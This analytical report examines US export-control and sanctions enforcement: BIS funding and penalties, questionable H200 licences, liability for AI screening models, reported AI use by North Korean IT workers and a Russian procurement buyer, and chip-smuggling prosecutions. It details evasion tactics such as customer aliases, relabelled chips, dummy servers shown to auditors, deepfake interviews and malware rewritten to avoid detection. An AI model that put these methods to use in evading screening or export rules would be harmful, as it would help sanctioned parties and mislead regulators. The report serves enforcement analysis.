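The Trump administration asked Congress for a much bigger Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requests $303 million and 830 positions, up from a base of $191 million and 585 positions. Of the increase, $106 million and 226 positions would go toward hiring more enforcement agents and more than doubling the number of officers abroad. The other $6 million and 19 positions are mainly for specialist engineers. Congress provided $235 million for fiscal 2026, a 23% increase over the base and less than half the increase the administration wanted.

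BIS has staffing problems as well as funding problems. In June 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not assessed its long-term staffing and skill needs, although its workload was growing (summarized in GAO's *Export Controls*, 2025). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), another law firm's review, describes significant staff turnover and slower licensing. BIS's own figures show that the average time per application rose only slightly, from 60 days in 2024 to 62 in 2025, though the law firm's review also covers part of 2026.

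Penalties rose much faster than the budget. BIS counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties in 2025, some twenty times the $16 million of 2024, and 162 indictments, up from 112. Civil penalties made up $108 million of the 2025 total, and $95 million of that came from a single settlement. The other 52 civil cases came to about $13 million, or roughly $250,000 each, which is not far above the $10 million in civil penalties for all of 2024.

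The $95 million came from Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes chip-design software. In July 2025 it admitted selling to a Chinese military university that BIS had put on the Entity List over work linked to nuclear weapons. The Justice Department separately obtained nearly $118 million in fines and forfeitures, and after the two agencies credited some payments against each other, Cadence owed a little over $140 million in total. According to court papers, its head of sales in China had told colleagues to use an alias for the customer in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters. Screening the alias would have found no match, and investigators could prove intent from emails.

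In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, agreed to pay BIS $252 million for exporting equipment to a company on the Entity List. BIS says this was the maximum the law allowed and its second-largest stand-alone penalty. If the limit was twice the value of the goods, the shipments were worth about $126 million.

The BIS report does not credit an AI tool with finding either case, or with the Super Micro server-smuggling investigation that it also lists among its landmarks. Software could still have supplied a lead, since once investigators have a company's emails, a court does not need to hear why they first asked for them. The published record therefore gives no way to estimate what AI has added. The record also covers much more than dual-use technology. The criminal convictions that BIS lists for fiscal 2025 include one for conspiring to distribute heroin and fentanyl,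 in a case involving drones sent to Mexico, and another concerning stolen cars.

### The licence for a firm with an empty office

A basic check seems to have failed in the licensing of Nvidia's H200 chips. On 7 November 2026 the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department had approved New Matrix, a Chinese firm, to assemble the chips into AI servers. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), The Business Times' reprint of the story, describes the firm's listed address in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing as an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the park's property managers had no record of it.

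The firm was 17 months old, so it was founded around June 2025, about six months before President Trump allowed H200 sales. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

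In September, the newspaper had already found an apparently unused office at Maginfra, another approved company, which analysts link to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. Roughly two dozen Chinese firms, including Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business, have clearance to buy or handle H200s, and most are probably easier to locate than Maginfra.

An empty office does not prove that a company is a front, because a firm can register one address and work at another, or lease a building that isn't ready. No US agency has concluded that New Matrix belongs to Wise Road. But a company that assembles servers needs a factory or a contractor, and BIS could have asked to see one. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* quotes Liza Tobin, a former White House official for China, who doubts that either the Commerce Department or Nvidia is doing the necessary checks.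 A BIS spokesman said the agency carefully reviews every application for national security risks and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026.

The rule makes this kind of failure possible. The laboratory tests it requires confirm what the chips are but not who is buying them. Its text in the Federal Register (2026) also requires applicants to list remote users in China and several other countries, but BIS and the other reviewing agencies then decide based on the records and information they receive in the application process. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule made no difference here because these sales needed a licence anyway, and reviewers could consider much smaller stakes and looser ties than that rule covers.

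They may have been under pressure not to. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that some went through over the objections of other agencies. If these reports are right, better software for tracing owners would have made little difference. It could have alerted a reviewer to Wise Road, but Kessler could still have overruled the reviewer.

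BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many chips any of these firms received.

### Who is responsible when a model misses a match

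Under strict liability, a company may have to pay a fine when its software misses a sanctioned customer, while officials who misjudge a licence application do not. In 2019 Apple paid OFAC about $467,000 in a case where its screening program had failed to match "SIS DOO", a Slovenian developer's name in its records, with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list. In January 2026 OFSI fined Bank of Scotland £160,000 over an account held by a sanctioned man whose passport spelled his name differently from the British list. An LLM would probably have caught both matches, since the models in the Federal Reserve study handled abbreviations and variant spellings well.

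A compliance officer may still hesitate to switch to a more accurate model. Suppose a bank's old program catches 60 of every 100 payments that violate sanctions, and a new model catches 95. If the old program would have caught 2 of the 5 that the new model misses, the bank has to tell OFAC that it replaced software that would have stopped them. The bank can explain the old program's misses by pointing to the rule and the threshold that let a payment through, but it may have no explanation for the misses of an opaque model, whose reasoning people cannot trace.

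Asking a model to explain its output is less useful than it seems, as the Qwen model's misses in Huyut's test showed. A bank can still record the inputs, the model's version, its score and the person who approved the decision. This record is closer to an audit trail than an explanation, but it lets an examiner rerun the case.

Regulators have not banned opaque models. Silent Eight's *AI and Machine Learning in Sanctions Screening* (2025) says that OFAC and other regulators still expect firms to understand, explain and control whatever they use. Silent Eight sells screening software, so it has an interest in presenting such products as acceptable. In December 2018 FinCEN and the US banking regulators told banks that an unsuccessful pilot of new technology would not by itself lead to criticism from examiners. This made it somewhat safer for banks to experiment, but the statement concerned money-laundering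 controls and OFAC did not sign it. The Treasury Department's *GENIUS Act Illicit Finance Innovation Congressional Report* (March 2026) reviewed new methods that financial institutions use, or could use, against illicit finance in digital assets, including sanctions evasion.

Arnold's RUSI study proposes going further, with a safe harbour for opaque models that would protect firms from penalties as long as they meet conditions set in advance. The argument for this is that strict liability rewards firms for using methods they can defend, even when other methods catch more violations.

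The main objection is that a safe harbour would bring back ignorance as a defence. A bank protected for running an approved model would have less reason to investigate a doubtful customer the model had cleared. Approval would also go out of date, because a model that did well on last year's names might do badly on new aliases or another script. Evaders could concentrate on the weaknesses of whichever models most banks had adopted. Regulators with budgets like that of BIS would have to judge systems that even their makers cannot fully explain.

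OFAC already reduces fines for firms with sound compliance programmes, so it is also unclear how much more protection they need. But these reductions are discretionary, and a bank cannot know beforehand how OFAC will judge its software.

Whether the bargain was worth it would depend on its conditions. A regulator could limit protection to firms that ran the old and new systems side by side for a period, had people recheck a random sample of the alerts the model cleared, and reported the misses. Banks would then have to tell the regulator how often their models fail, which they now have good reason to keep to themselves. But because true matches are rare, a random sample would reveal few misses unless it was very large. Regulators would need to add test customers whose status they already knew, much as Huyut did.

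## Case reports and expert assessments of AI used to evade sanctions

Test customers are useful only if they resemble the people trying to evade sanctions. Some of those people now use AI themselves, and most of what outsiders know about this comes from case reports and expert judgement.

The fullest assessment is Arnold's RUSI study. Between June and November 2025, he interviewed AI experts, spoke informally to people in bodies such as intergovernmental organisations, and read official reports and other literature. He had served on the UN Panel of Experts on North Korea from 2019 to 2021. Interviews and literature reviews can show what informed people are worried about, but not how often evaders use AI. The US State Department funded the research, and the US government relies heavily on sanctions and wants other countries to enforce them.

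Under Arnold's typology, using a chatbot to write a false CV is AI-assisted evasion, because the AI helps with one step and people do the rest. Evasion would be AI-enabled if someone told a system to move money to an offshore account and the system chose the companies, payments and timing itself. Arnold expects evaders to move from AI-assisted to AI-enabled methods, and thinks governments and firms will have to adapt within three to five years. He doesn't always keep to this distinction. He describes North Korea's generated personas and live deepfakes as "AI-enabled", although each helps with a single step.

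His study also moves quickly between what evaders have done and what they could do. Some of its claims are observed, meaning a named source has seen the practice in a real case. Others are plausible, because existing tools could do what evaders already do by hand. The rest are forecasts that depend on AI running operations in a way nobody has yet reported among sanctions evaders.

In June 2025 the Financial Action Task Force said that the evidence on AI was "too nascent to draw conclusions". In *Beware the Robots*, a RUSI commentary published soon afterwards, Arnold criticised this as a lack of forward thinking. Several better-documented cases have come out since.

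### North Korean IT workers

In 2017 the UN Security Council ordered member states to send North Korea's overseas labourers home by December 2019. The pandemic then cut off much of the country's other income, and North Korea turned to remote work. Thousands of its IT workers posed as people of other nationalities. According to US guidance from 2022, one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year. Much of the money goes to the regime, so an employer can break US sanctions without knowing whom it has hired.

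The best-known court case is that of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman sentenced to 102 months in prison in July 2025. *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), a notice from the IRS, which helped investigate the case, reports that she helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 US companies using 68 stolen identities. The scheme brought in more than $17 million. The companies sent laptops to her home, where she ran a "laptop farm" that made the workers appear to be in the United States. She shipped another 49 devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She also forged payroll cheques and passed on the workers' wages. Chapman pleaded guilty, though Fortune (2025) reported that she claimed to have helped unwittingly.

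The IRS's account does not mention AI. The scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, according to WUFT's *Arizona woman to serve 8 years for identity theft scheme* (2025), and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most of the scheme took place before chatbots were in wide use. The 309 companies and $17 million therefore show how much ordinary identity theft and a house full of laptops could achieve.

The scheme earned about $55,000 per company, well under a year's pay for most US software developers, so many of the jobs were probably short or part-time. A scheme like this has to keep winning new jobs, and AI could help with the steady supply of CVs, cover letters and interviews that this takes.

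The evidence of AI use comes from the FBI and from companies whose services the workers use. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, which takes its title from the company's name for the group, draws on the workers' email accounts and their sign-ins to customers' systems. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) brings that account up to date. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes how the workers used Claude, the company's family of models. Taken with the court case, these sources separate the AI from the ordinary fraud:

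| Step | Ordinary fraud | Reported use of AI | Who reported the AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an identity | Stolen or rented names, birth dates and identity numbers | Workers' faces swapped into stolen documents | Microsoft |
| Applying | Fake profiles, often sent through staffing agencies | Invented careers, with CVs and letters fitted to each advertisement | Microsoft, Anthropic |
| Interviews | Scripts, paid stand-ins, excuses for a broken camera | Voice changing and face swapping | Microsoft, FBI |
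| Doing the job | Trained programmers | Help with code and with messages to colleagues | Anthropic, Microsoft |
| Appearing to be in the country | Laptop farms and tools that disguise an internet connection | None | – |
| Getting paid | Accomplices' bank accounts, forged payroll cheques | None | – |

The strongest evidence for the first two rows comes from the workers' own files. In October 2024 Microsoft's researchers found a public repository containing real and AI-enhanced photographs of suspected workers, their CVs and email accounts, playbooks for identity theft, and a sheet recording their work and the payments they received. Some CVs under different names had versions of the same photograph.

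The evidence for live deepfakes is weaker. In January 2025 the FBI said that workers had used face-swapping technology in video job interviews. Microsoft said later that year that it had not seen anyone combine AI voice and video in this way. By March 2026 it listed live deepfake video among the practices it had observed across many hostile groups, but its specific example from North Korean interviews was voice-changing software. The evidence that workers have used live face swapping therefore rests on the FBI's statement, and nobody has published how common it is.

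According to Anthropic, front-end web development, which builds the parts of a site that users see, made up 61% of the workers' use of Claude. Scripting and general programming made up 26%, interview preparation 10% and server-side work 3%. About 80% of the use was consistent with already holding a job. Anthropic's simulated examples include a worker asking what the symbol "^_^" means, presumably after a colleague had used it. The company concluded that these workers could not write code or communicate professionally without Claude, and that AI had removed the need for years of training at North Korean universities.

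The data do not fully support that conclusion. US prosecutors describe the workers as highly skilled, and some employers have told Microsoft that these workers were among their most talented staff. Anthropic sees only the questions people ask its models, so a programmer who needs little help will hardly appear in its records. It also found many of the accounts by following up public reporting and tips from other companies, and it did not publish the total. The percentages describe that group and may not hold for the thousands of other workers.

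Anthropic also thinks each worker can probably now hold several jobs at once. This is plausible, but the Chapman scheme already averaged more than four companies per stolen identity, mostly without chatbots. No source estimates how much of the workers' income is due to AI.

More recent enforcement also leaves AI's role unclear. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes OFAC's March 2026 sanctions on six people and two entities in North Korea, Vietnam, Laos and Spain that had helped the workers. A month later, the Justice Department announced the sentencing of two Americans over a scheme that had raised more than $5 million. Shaheen and colleagues say the schemes OFAC targeted used AI tools as well as stolen identities, but they do not say what the AI contributed.

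### A Russian procurement manager

The clearest published case of AI being used to evade export controls came after Arnold's study. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and used Claude to buy dual-use goods. The user was looking for German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand space-grade solar wafers and aircrew oxygen equipment, all through suppliers or distributors in China.

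Claude helped find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong and drafted requests for quotations in English, Chinese and Russian that concealed who would use the goods. The manager said the sensors were for civilian biomedical work, but the manager's briefings for a director acknowledged the European controls and explained how the purchases would get round them. The briefings are unusually good evidence of intent, which investigators normally have to infer from odd routes and paperwork.

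The manager also combined Claude with agents that could operate a web browser. The agents collected prices and links for about 40 items per tender, merged spreadsheets and copied the results into project-management tools. Anthropic says this setup automated work that would have occupied a procurement clerk. The scheme was still AI-assisted by Arnold's definition, since the manager chose the goods and reported to a superior.

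Anthropic does not say whether any of the controlled goods reached Russia, and for some orders it could not confirm that the customer was connected with the government or the defence industry. One case also cannot show how common the practice is. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases, not typical ones, and it sees only its own users. Developers have no record of evaders who run models on private servers.

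### Forged documents and shell companies

AI-altered identity documents are the kind of forgery with the strongest evidence. Besides Microsoft's evidence on the IT workers, Arnold cites a November 2024 alert from FinCEN, which had seen banks report more suspected deepfakes since 2023, often in altered or invented identity documents. Because these reports record only suspicions, the rise may mean that there were more deepfakes, or that bank staff had read about them and started to look. The reports also concerned fraud in general, not only sanctions evasion.

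Arnold warns that generative AI can forge invoices, shipping papers and end-user certificates, which state who will finally use the goods. His examples of forged trade documents involve older methods. The Soviet Union falsified shipping papers in the 1970s to get round Western export controls, and North Korea has used fake ship registrations to hide the owners of smuggling vessels. His warning is plausible, but he does not identify a sanctions case in which AI forged the trade papers. The emails in the Russian case come close, but they contained false statements about the buyer that a person could have written without AI.

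AI is a concern here because it could help forgers avoid the mistakes that expose them. A weight on the invoice may not match the packing list, or the same telephone number may appear in two companies' files. Arnold recalls that errors in the registration of a ship called the *Koti* led UN investigators to evasion networks they had not known about. A language model that filled in every form consistently, with different details for each company, would deprive investigators of such leads.

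Arnold applies the same reasoning to shell companies. Ocean Maritime Management, one of North Korea's largest sanctions-busting networks, had dozens of them. In his 2025 commentary, he suggested that AI could feasibly create hundreds or thousands of similar networks, "all mathematically optimised" to avoid detection. Current models can easily generate names, websites and registration forms. The optimisation is a forecast, as he describes no system that has done it, and the designer would need to know how the detectors work.

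Paperwork may not be the main obstacle for an evader. A shell company is of little use without a bank account, and a new company has no trading history, which is itself a warning sign. AI might make registration almost effortless without solving either problem. The identity checks for opening accounts can be beaten, however. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking criminal group had used bots to open accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces, pass the identity checks and store the verified accounts for later use. The group's motive was money, and Anthropic does not connect it to sanctions evasion, but a sanctioned buyer would need the same kind of account.

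### Cryptocurrency and the probing of screening systems

Sanctioned states use cryptocurrency. North Korea has done so since 2016, and in early 2025 hackers linked to it stole more than $1.5 billion in a single theft. In September 2025 the US Justice Department tried to seize a cryptocurrency wallet belonging to an Iranian company that makes navigation modules for military drones. The company had used Tether, a currency pegged to the dollar, to avoid the scrutiny that bank payments receive.

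AI's contribution to this is much less clear. Arnold describes systems that would watch how investigators trace funds and adjust the size, timing and route of payments in response. They could also spread money over thousands of wallets faster than an exchange could react. He gives no case in which an AI model laundered a sanctioned party's money. Conventional software can already split payments and move them between wallets, so a fast or complicated trail is not evidence of AI. Arnold's idea is plausible, but the launderer still has to end up with money that someone will accept. According to Shaheen and colleagues, Tether's issuer coordinated with OFAC in April 2026 to freeze $344 million at addresses linked to sanctions evasion and criminal networks. Such a freeze works however complicated the route was, as long as someone has identified the address.

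Arnold is least consistent on adversarial probing, which means testing a screening system to learn what it will let through. In his summary, proliferators are "beginning to" do this with AI. The chapter on the subject describes only what such systems "could feasibly" do, including choosing a false customs description according to how strict each port is. It cites no instance, so on that evidence the use of AI to probe sanctions controls is a forecast.

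Anthropic describes a similar tactic against security software, in which a Russian espionage group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and rewrote the malware until they no longer did. Hackers can run such tests privately and as often as they like. Testing a bank's sanctions screening is slower and riskier because it usually means sending a real payment under some identity, the bank may hold the payment for reasons unrelated to sanctions, and each failure leaves a record. This difference would shrink if many banks relied on the same widely available software.

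Shaheen and colleagues also list reverse-engineering of transaction monitoring among six ways AI may help evaders. In a note under the list, the lawyers explain how they produced it: "The authors asked AI." The list is therefore not evidence that anyone has done these things. Most of the items also resemble points in Arnold's 2025 commentary, and a model asked such a question may simply repeat published speculation. A reader who treated the study and the law firm's list as independent sources could be counting one opinion twice.

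### Autonomous agents

In Arnold's most ambitious scenario, a person gives AI agents a goal, such as moving a sum between two accounts with as little risk of detection as possible. The agents then run the shell companies, make the payments and produce false identities as needed. Banks and company-formation services increasingly offer connections that software can use directly, which would let agents do much of this without a person filling in forms.

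Arnold thinks the most serious effect would be on how police break up networks. Investigators usually look for the people a network cannot easily replace, because new members take months to find and trust. Software agents can be copied in moments, and might keep operating after police had arrested everyone who set them up.

The technical side of this forecast has become more credible since he finished his research. In March 2026 Microsoft had not yet seen hostile groups use agents on a large scale, which it attributed to unreliability and operational risk, but it described one North Korean group that used agentic tools to build fake company websites, set up servers and test malware. By September, Anthropic was reporting that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the hacking operations it described. In one theft of data belonging to about 200 organisations, AI agents did nearly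 all the work.

These were hacking operations, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money from them. Nobody has published a case in which agents ran a sanctions-evasion scheme from start to finish. The closest case is that of the Russian procurement manager, whose agents collected prices and updated spreadsheets.

If an evader's AI agents run on a commercial model, the developer can stop them all at once by closing the accounts, which no police force could do to a human network. This safeguard is only partial. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that was secretly reselling access to its models, but the operator returned within days. A developer also has no control over a model that runs on the evader's own computers.

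### How defenders respond

Microsoft recommends that employers see a candidate on camera several times, ask the candidate to hold an identity document up to the lens, and check that the photograph and telephone number do not belong to other profiles. Current face-swapping software tends to produce visible errors when something passes in front of the face, the head moves quickly or the lighting changes. Microsoft gives no error rate for these checks, and the software will probably improve. The workers have also paid accomplices to appear in their place when they had to meet someone, and deepfake checks would not detect this. Employers therefore have to keep checking after the person starts work.

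Behaviour is harder to fake over several months. One common alert is for impossible travel, such as the same employee signing in from Arizona at nine o'clock and from north-eastern China, some 10,000 kilometres away, at eleven. Laptop farms are meant to prevent this by keeping the company's machine in the United States while the worker controls it from abroad. Microsoft therefore also looks for remote-control software installed as soon as the laptop arrives, and for people who are never on camera or work at odd hours. Its machine-learning system uses these and other signals to pick out suspicious accounts, which analysts review before Microsoft warns the employer. No single sign is conclusive, and some also fit honest employees who work from home and dislike video calls.

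The published results are mostly counts. Microsoft had suspended 3,000 of the workers' email accounts by mid-2025. Agarwal and Jamodkar, in a Microsoft post updated in January 2026, report more than 200 warnings to customers, each sent within 30 minutes of the first detection, and protection for over 40 organisations. The first detection may come long after a customer hired the worker. None of these figures is a detection rate, and Microsoft does not report false positives.

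AI developers can also close accounts before anyone uses them. In October 2024 Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. Losing access to one company's model did not stop the campaign, which went on to infect more than 140 victims. Illicit procurement is harder to catch than hacking because a request for a quotation or a list of suppliers looks like ordinary business, so Anthropic has to notice the pattern across many such requests.

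Arnold recommends using AI to check sets of trade documents for contradictions, such as a shipment of textiles listed at the weight of heavy machinery. He cites no test of how well this works. It should catch careless forgeries, but probably not a set of documents that one model generated together. Banks and customs offices would get more from comparing the documents with information the forger does not control, such as the weight measured at the port or the records of the office that supposedly issued a certificate.

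The only measured gain Arnold reports comes from Project Hertha, an experiment on payment data by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. He writes that AI models were 26% better at identifying new criminal behaviour that rule-based systems "missed entirely". A percentage gain over a system that caught nothing has no meaning, so the 26% must have some other baseline. Without figures for false positives, it is also hard to say whether a bank could use the models. The experiment concerned financial crime in general, not sanctions evaders who use AI.

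Arnold argues that banks are at a disadvantage because privacy law stops them from pooling customers' data across borders, while evaders can train models on leaked records. He proposes a protected environment where banks could combine pseudonymized transaction records. He also proposes that payment systems automatically freeze any chain of transfers that crosses, say, ten jurisdictions in ten seconds. An agent that spread the same transfers over a month would avoid the freeze.

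His most useful proposal for measuring this is to require large banks to undergo regular attacks by certified outside testers, who would use AI to look for weaknesses in the screening. Each exercise would produce a detection rate, as a test with made-up customers does, but for the methods of people trying to get through.

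## AI chip smuggling in court records and statistical estimates

US prosecutions give the most detailed public account of how people have moved restricted AI chips to China. They also supply most of the figures used to estimate how many chips got there. In November 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants accused of smuggling chips worth billions of dollars, in six investigations under the Trump administration.

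Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. A criminal complaint sets out enough evidence to justify an arrest. An indictment means that a grand jury, which usually hears only the prosecution's side, thought there was enough evidence for a trial. A guilty plea is an admission in court, but only by the person who makes it. The convictions described below all come from guilty pleas.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the smaller cases

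The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025. According to its *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, and he faced up to ten years in prison.

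The $160 million includes attempted smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates all chip smuggling to China, counts only 1,776 H100s from this case, the number its researchers believe reached China based on the plea deal. At $37,500 a chip, the price implied by the $300,000 server in earlier examples, those would be worth about $67 million.

Two other men in the case had been charged but not convicted when the department made its announcement. According to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, his associates bought Nvidia chips through straw purchasers who named customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers in several US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up company, SANDKYAN, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Prosecutors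 allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the US subsidiary of a large Chinese IT company, helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After US authorities detained a shipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released.

The department credited offices of BIS, Homeland Security and the FBI but did not explain in its announcement what first drew their attention.

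In November 2025 prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four people with exporting chips through a company called Janford Realtor, which had allegedly never handled a property deal. According to the indictment, 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, reached China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Agents stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Red-flag scores for shell companies are meant to flag mismatches like a property company buying AI processors. But the chips allegedly came from a reseller in Alabama, so Nvidia may never have seen Janford's name.

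In March 2026, prosecutors in Atlanta charged three men with conspiring to buy servers from a California hardware company and ship them to Thailand for diversion to China, according to The Washington Times (2026). The chips were worth about $170 million.

On 1 October 2026 agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns the California technology company Earthmade Computer. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announces a three-count indictment. Lui allegedly used the company to buy servers and send them to China without licences in 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes an alleged route through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. The delay between the alleged exports and the arrest suggests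 that some smuggling from 2025 and 2026 has yet to come to light.

### The Supermicro-linked indictment

The largest prosecution by far concerns servers made by Supermicro, a California company. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor they call a "fixer".

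The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang had executives at an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan before they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

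Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, the figure most reports of the case give. Prosecutors specifically say that $510 million of these went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that most of the other servers ended up there, on the grounds that Company-1 had nowhere near enough room to store or use them. The US government began requiring licences for H20 chips that April, which Epoch AI thinks increased the incentive to smuggle.

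As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the indictment as recounted in Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space.

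For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the machines that had already gone to China. Some of the dummies were displayed again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list might have missed the dummies. Switching on a random sample would have exposed them, though a warehouse may not have enough power to run an AI server.

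On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. Three were conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The fourth was obstruction of justice, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Sun is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027, and the terms of any cooperation with prosecutors have not been disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

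The case against the other two defendants is still undecided. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and that Chang has not appeared in court. According to Patel, the court postponed the trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro, which might matter to the defence.

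Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive wrote that the men had deceived the company, and its independent directors opened their own investigation. In August 2026 the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

### Megaspeed

The second-largest case, involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company and Nvidia customer, has produced no reported criminal charges. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), the company was called 7Road International until March 2023, and Swiftdata, a company formed in October 2023, now owns all of it. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million.

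Its accounts show only $844,555 of cash spent on investment in 2024, a tiny fraction of the rise in assets. One likely explanation is that it acquired the equipment on credit or under leases. That can be lawful, but it leaves unclear who was ultimately paying for the chips.

The suspicion of diversion rests largely on a gap between Megaspeed's reported imports and the equipment found at its sites. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Some may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Senator Cotton's office (October 2025) summarised reporting that US officials had found restricted chips still in their boxes at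 a Malaysian data centre, and that Megaspeed's offices in Malaysia and Singapore were nearly empty.

The Justice and Commerce Departments gave a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

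The only officers the company register lists for Megaspeed and its parent are two Singapore citizens, so it would not have led an investigator to Huang. Press reports say she stepped down as managing director in November 2023, but US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August.

BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that BIS added with it. All seven now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not find that diversion had happened.

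One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Reuters. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to protect its reputation. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could do more to settle the matter than anything published so far, if outsiders can check the results.

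Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since October 2025 for suspected breaches of Singaporean law. The government says it does not enforce other countries' export controls but does act against fraud. Under that approach, the offence would be deceiving someone in Singapore, such as a supplier misled about who would use the servers, and exporting them to China might not be an offence.

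### What recurs, and whether machine learning appears

The five US prosecutions share a pattern, which EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* and Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, also remark on:

| Case | Alleged or admitted disguise | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | Straw buyers, false brand, "generic computer parts" | US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty (October 2025); Gong and Yuan charged (late 2025) |
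| Janford Realtor, Florida | Property firm as a front, falsified papers | Malaysia, Thailand | Four charged (November 2025) |
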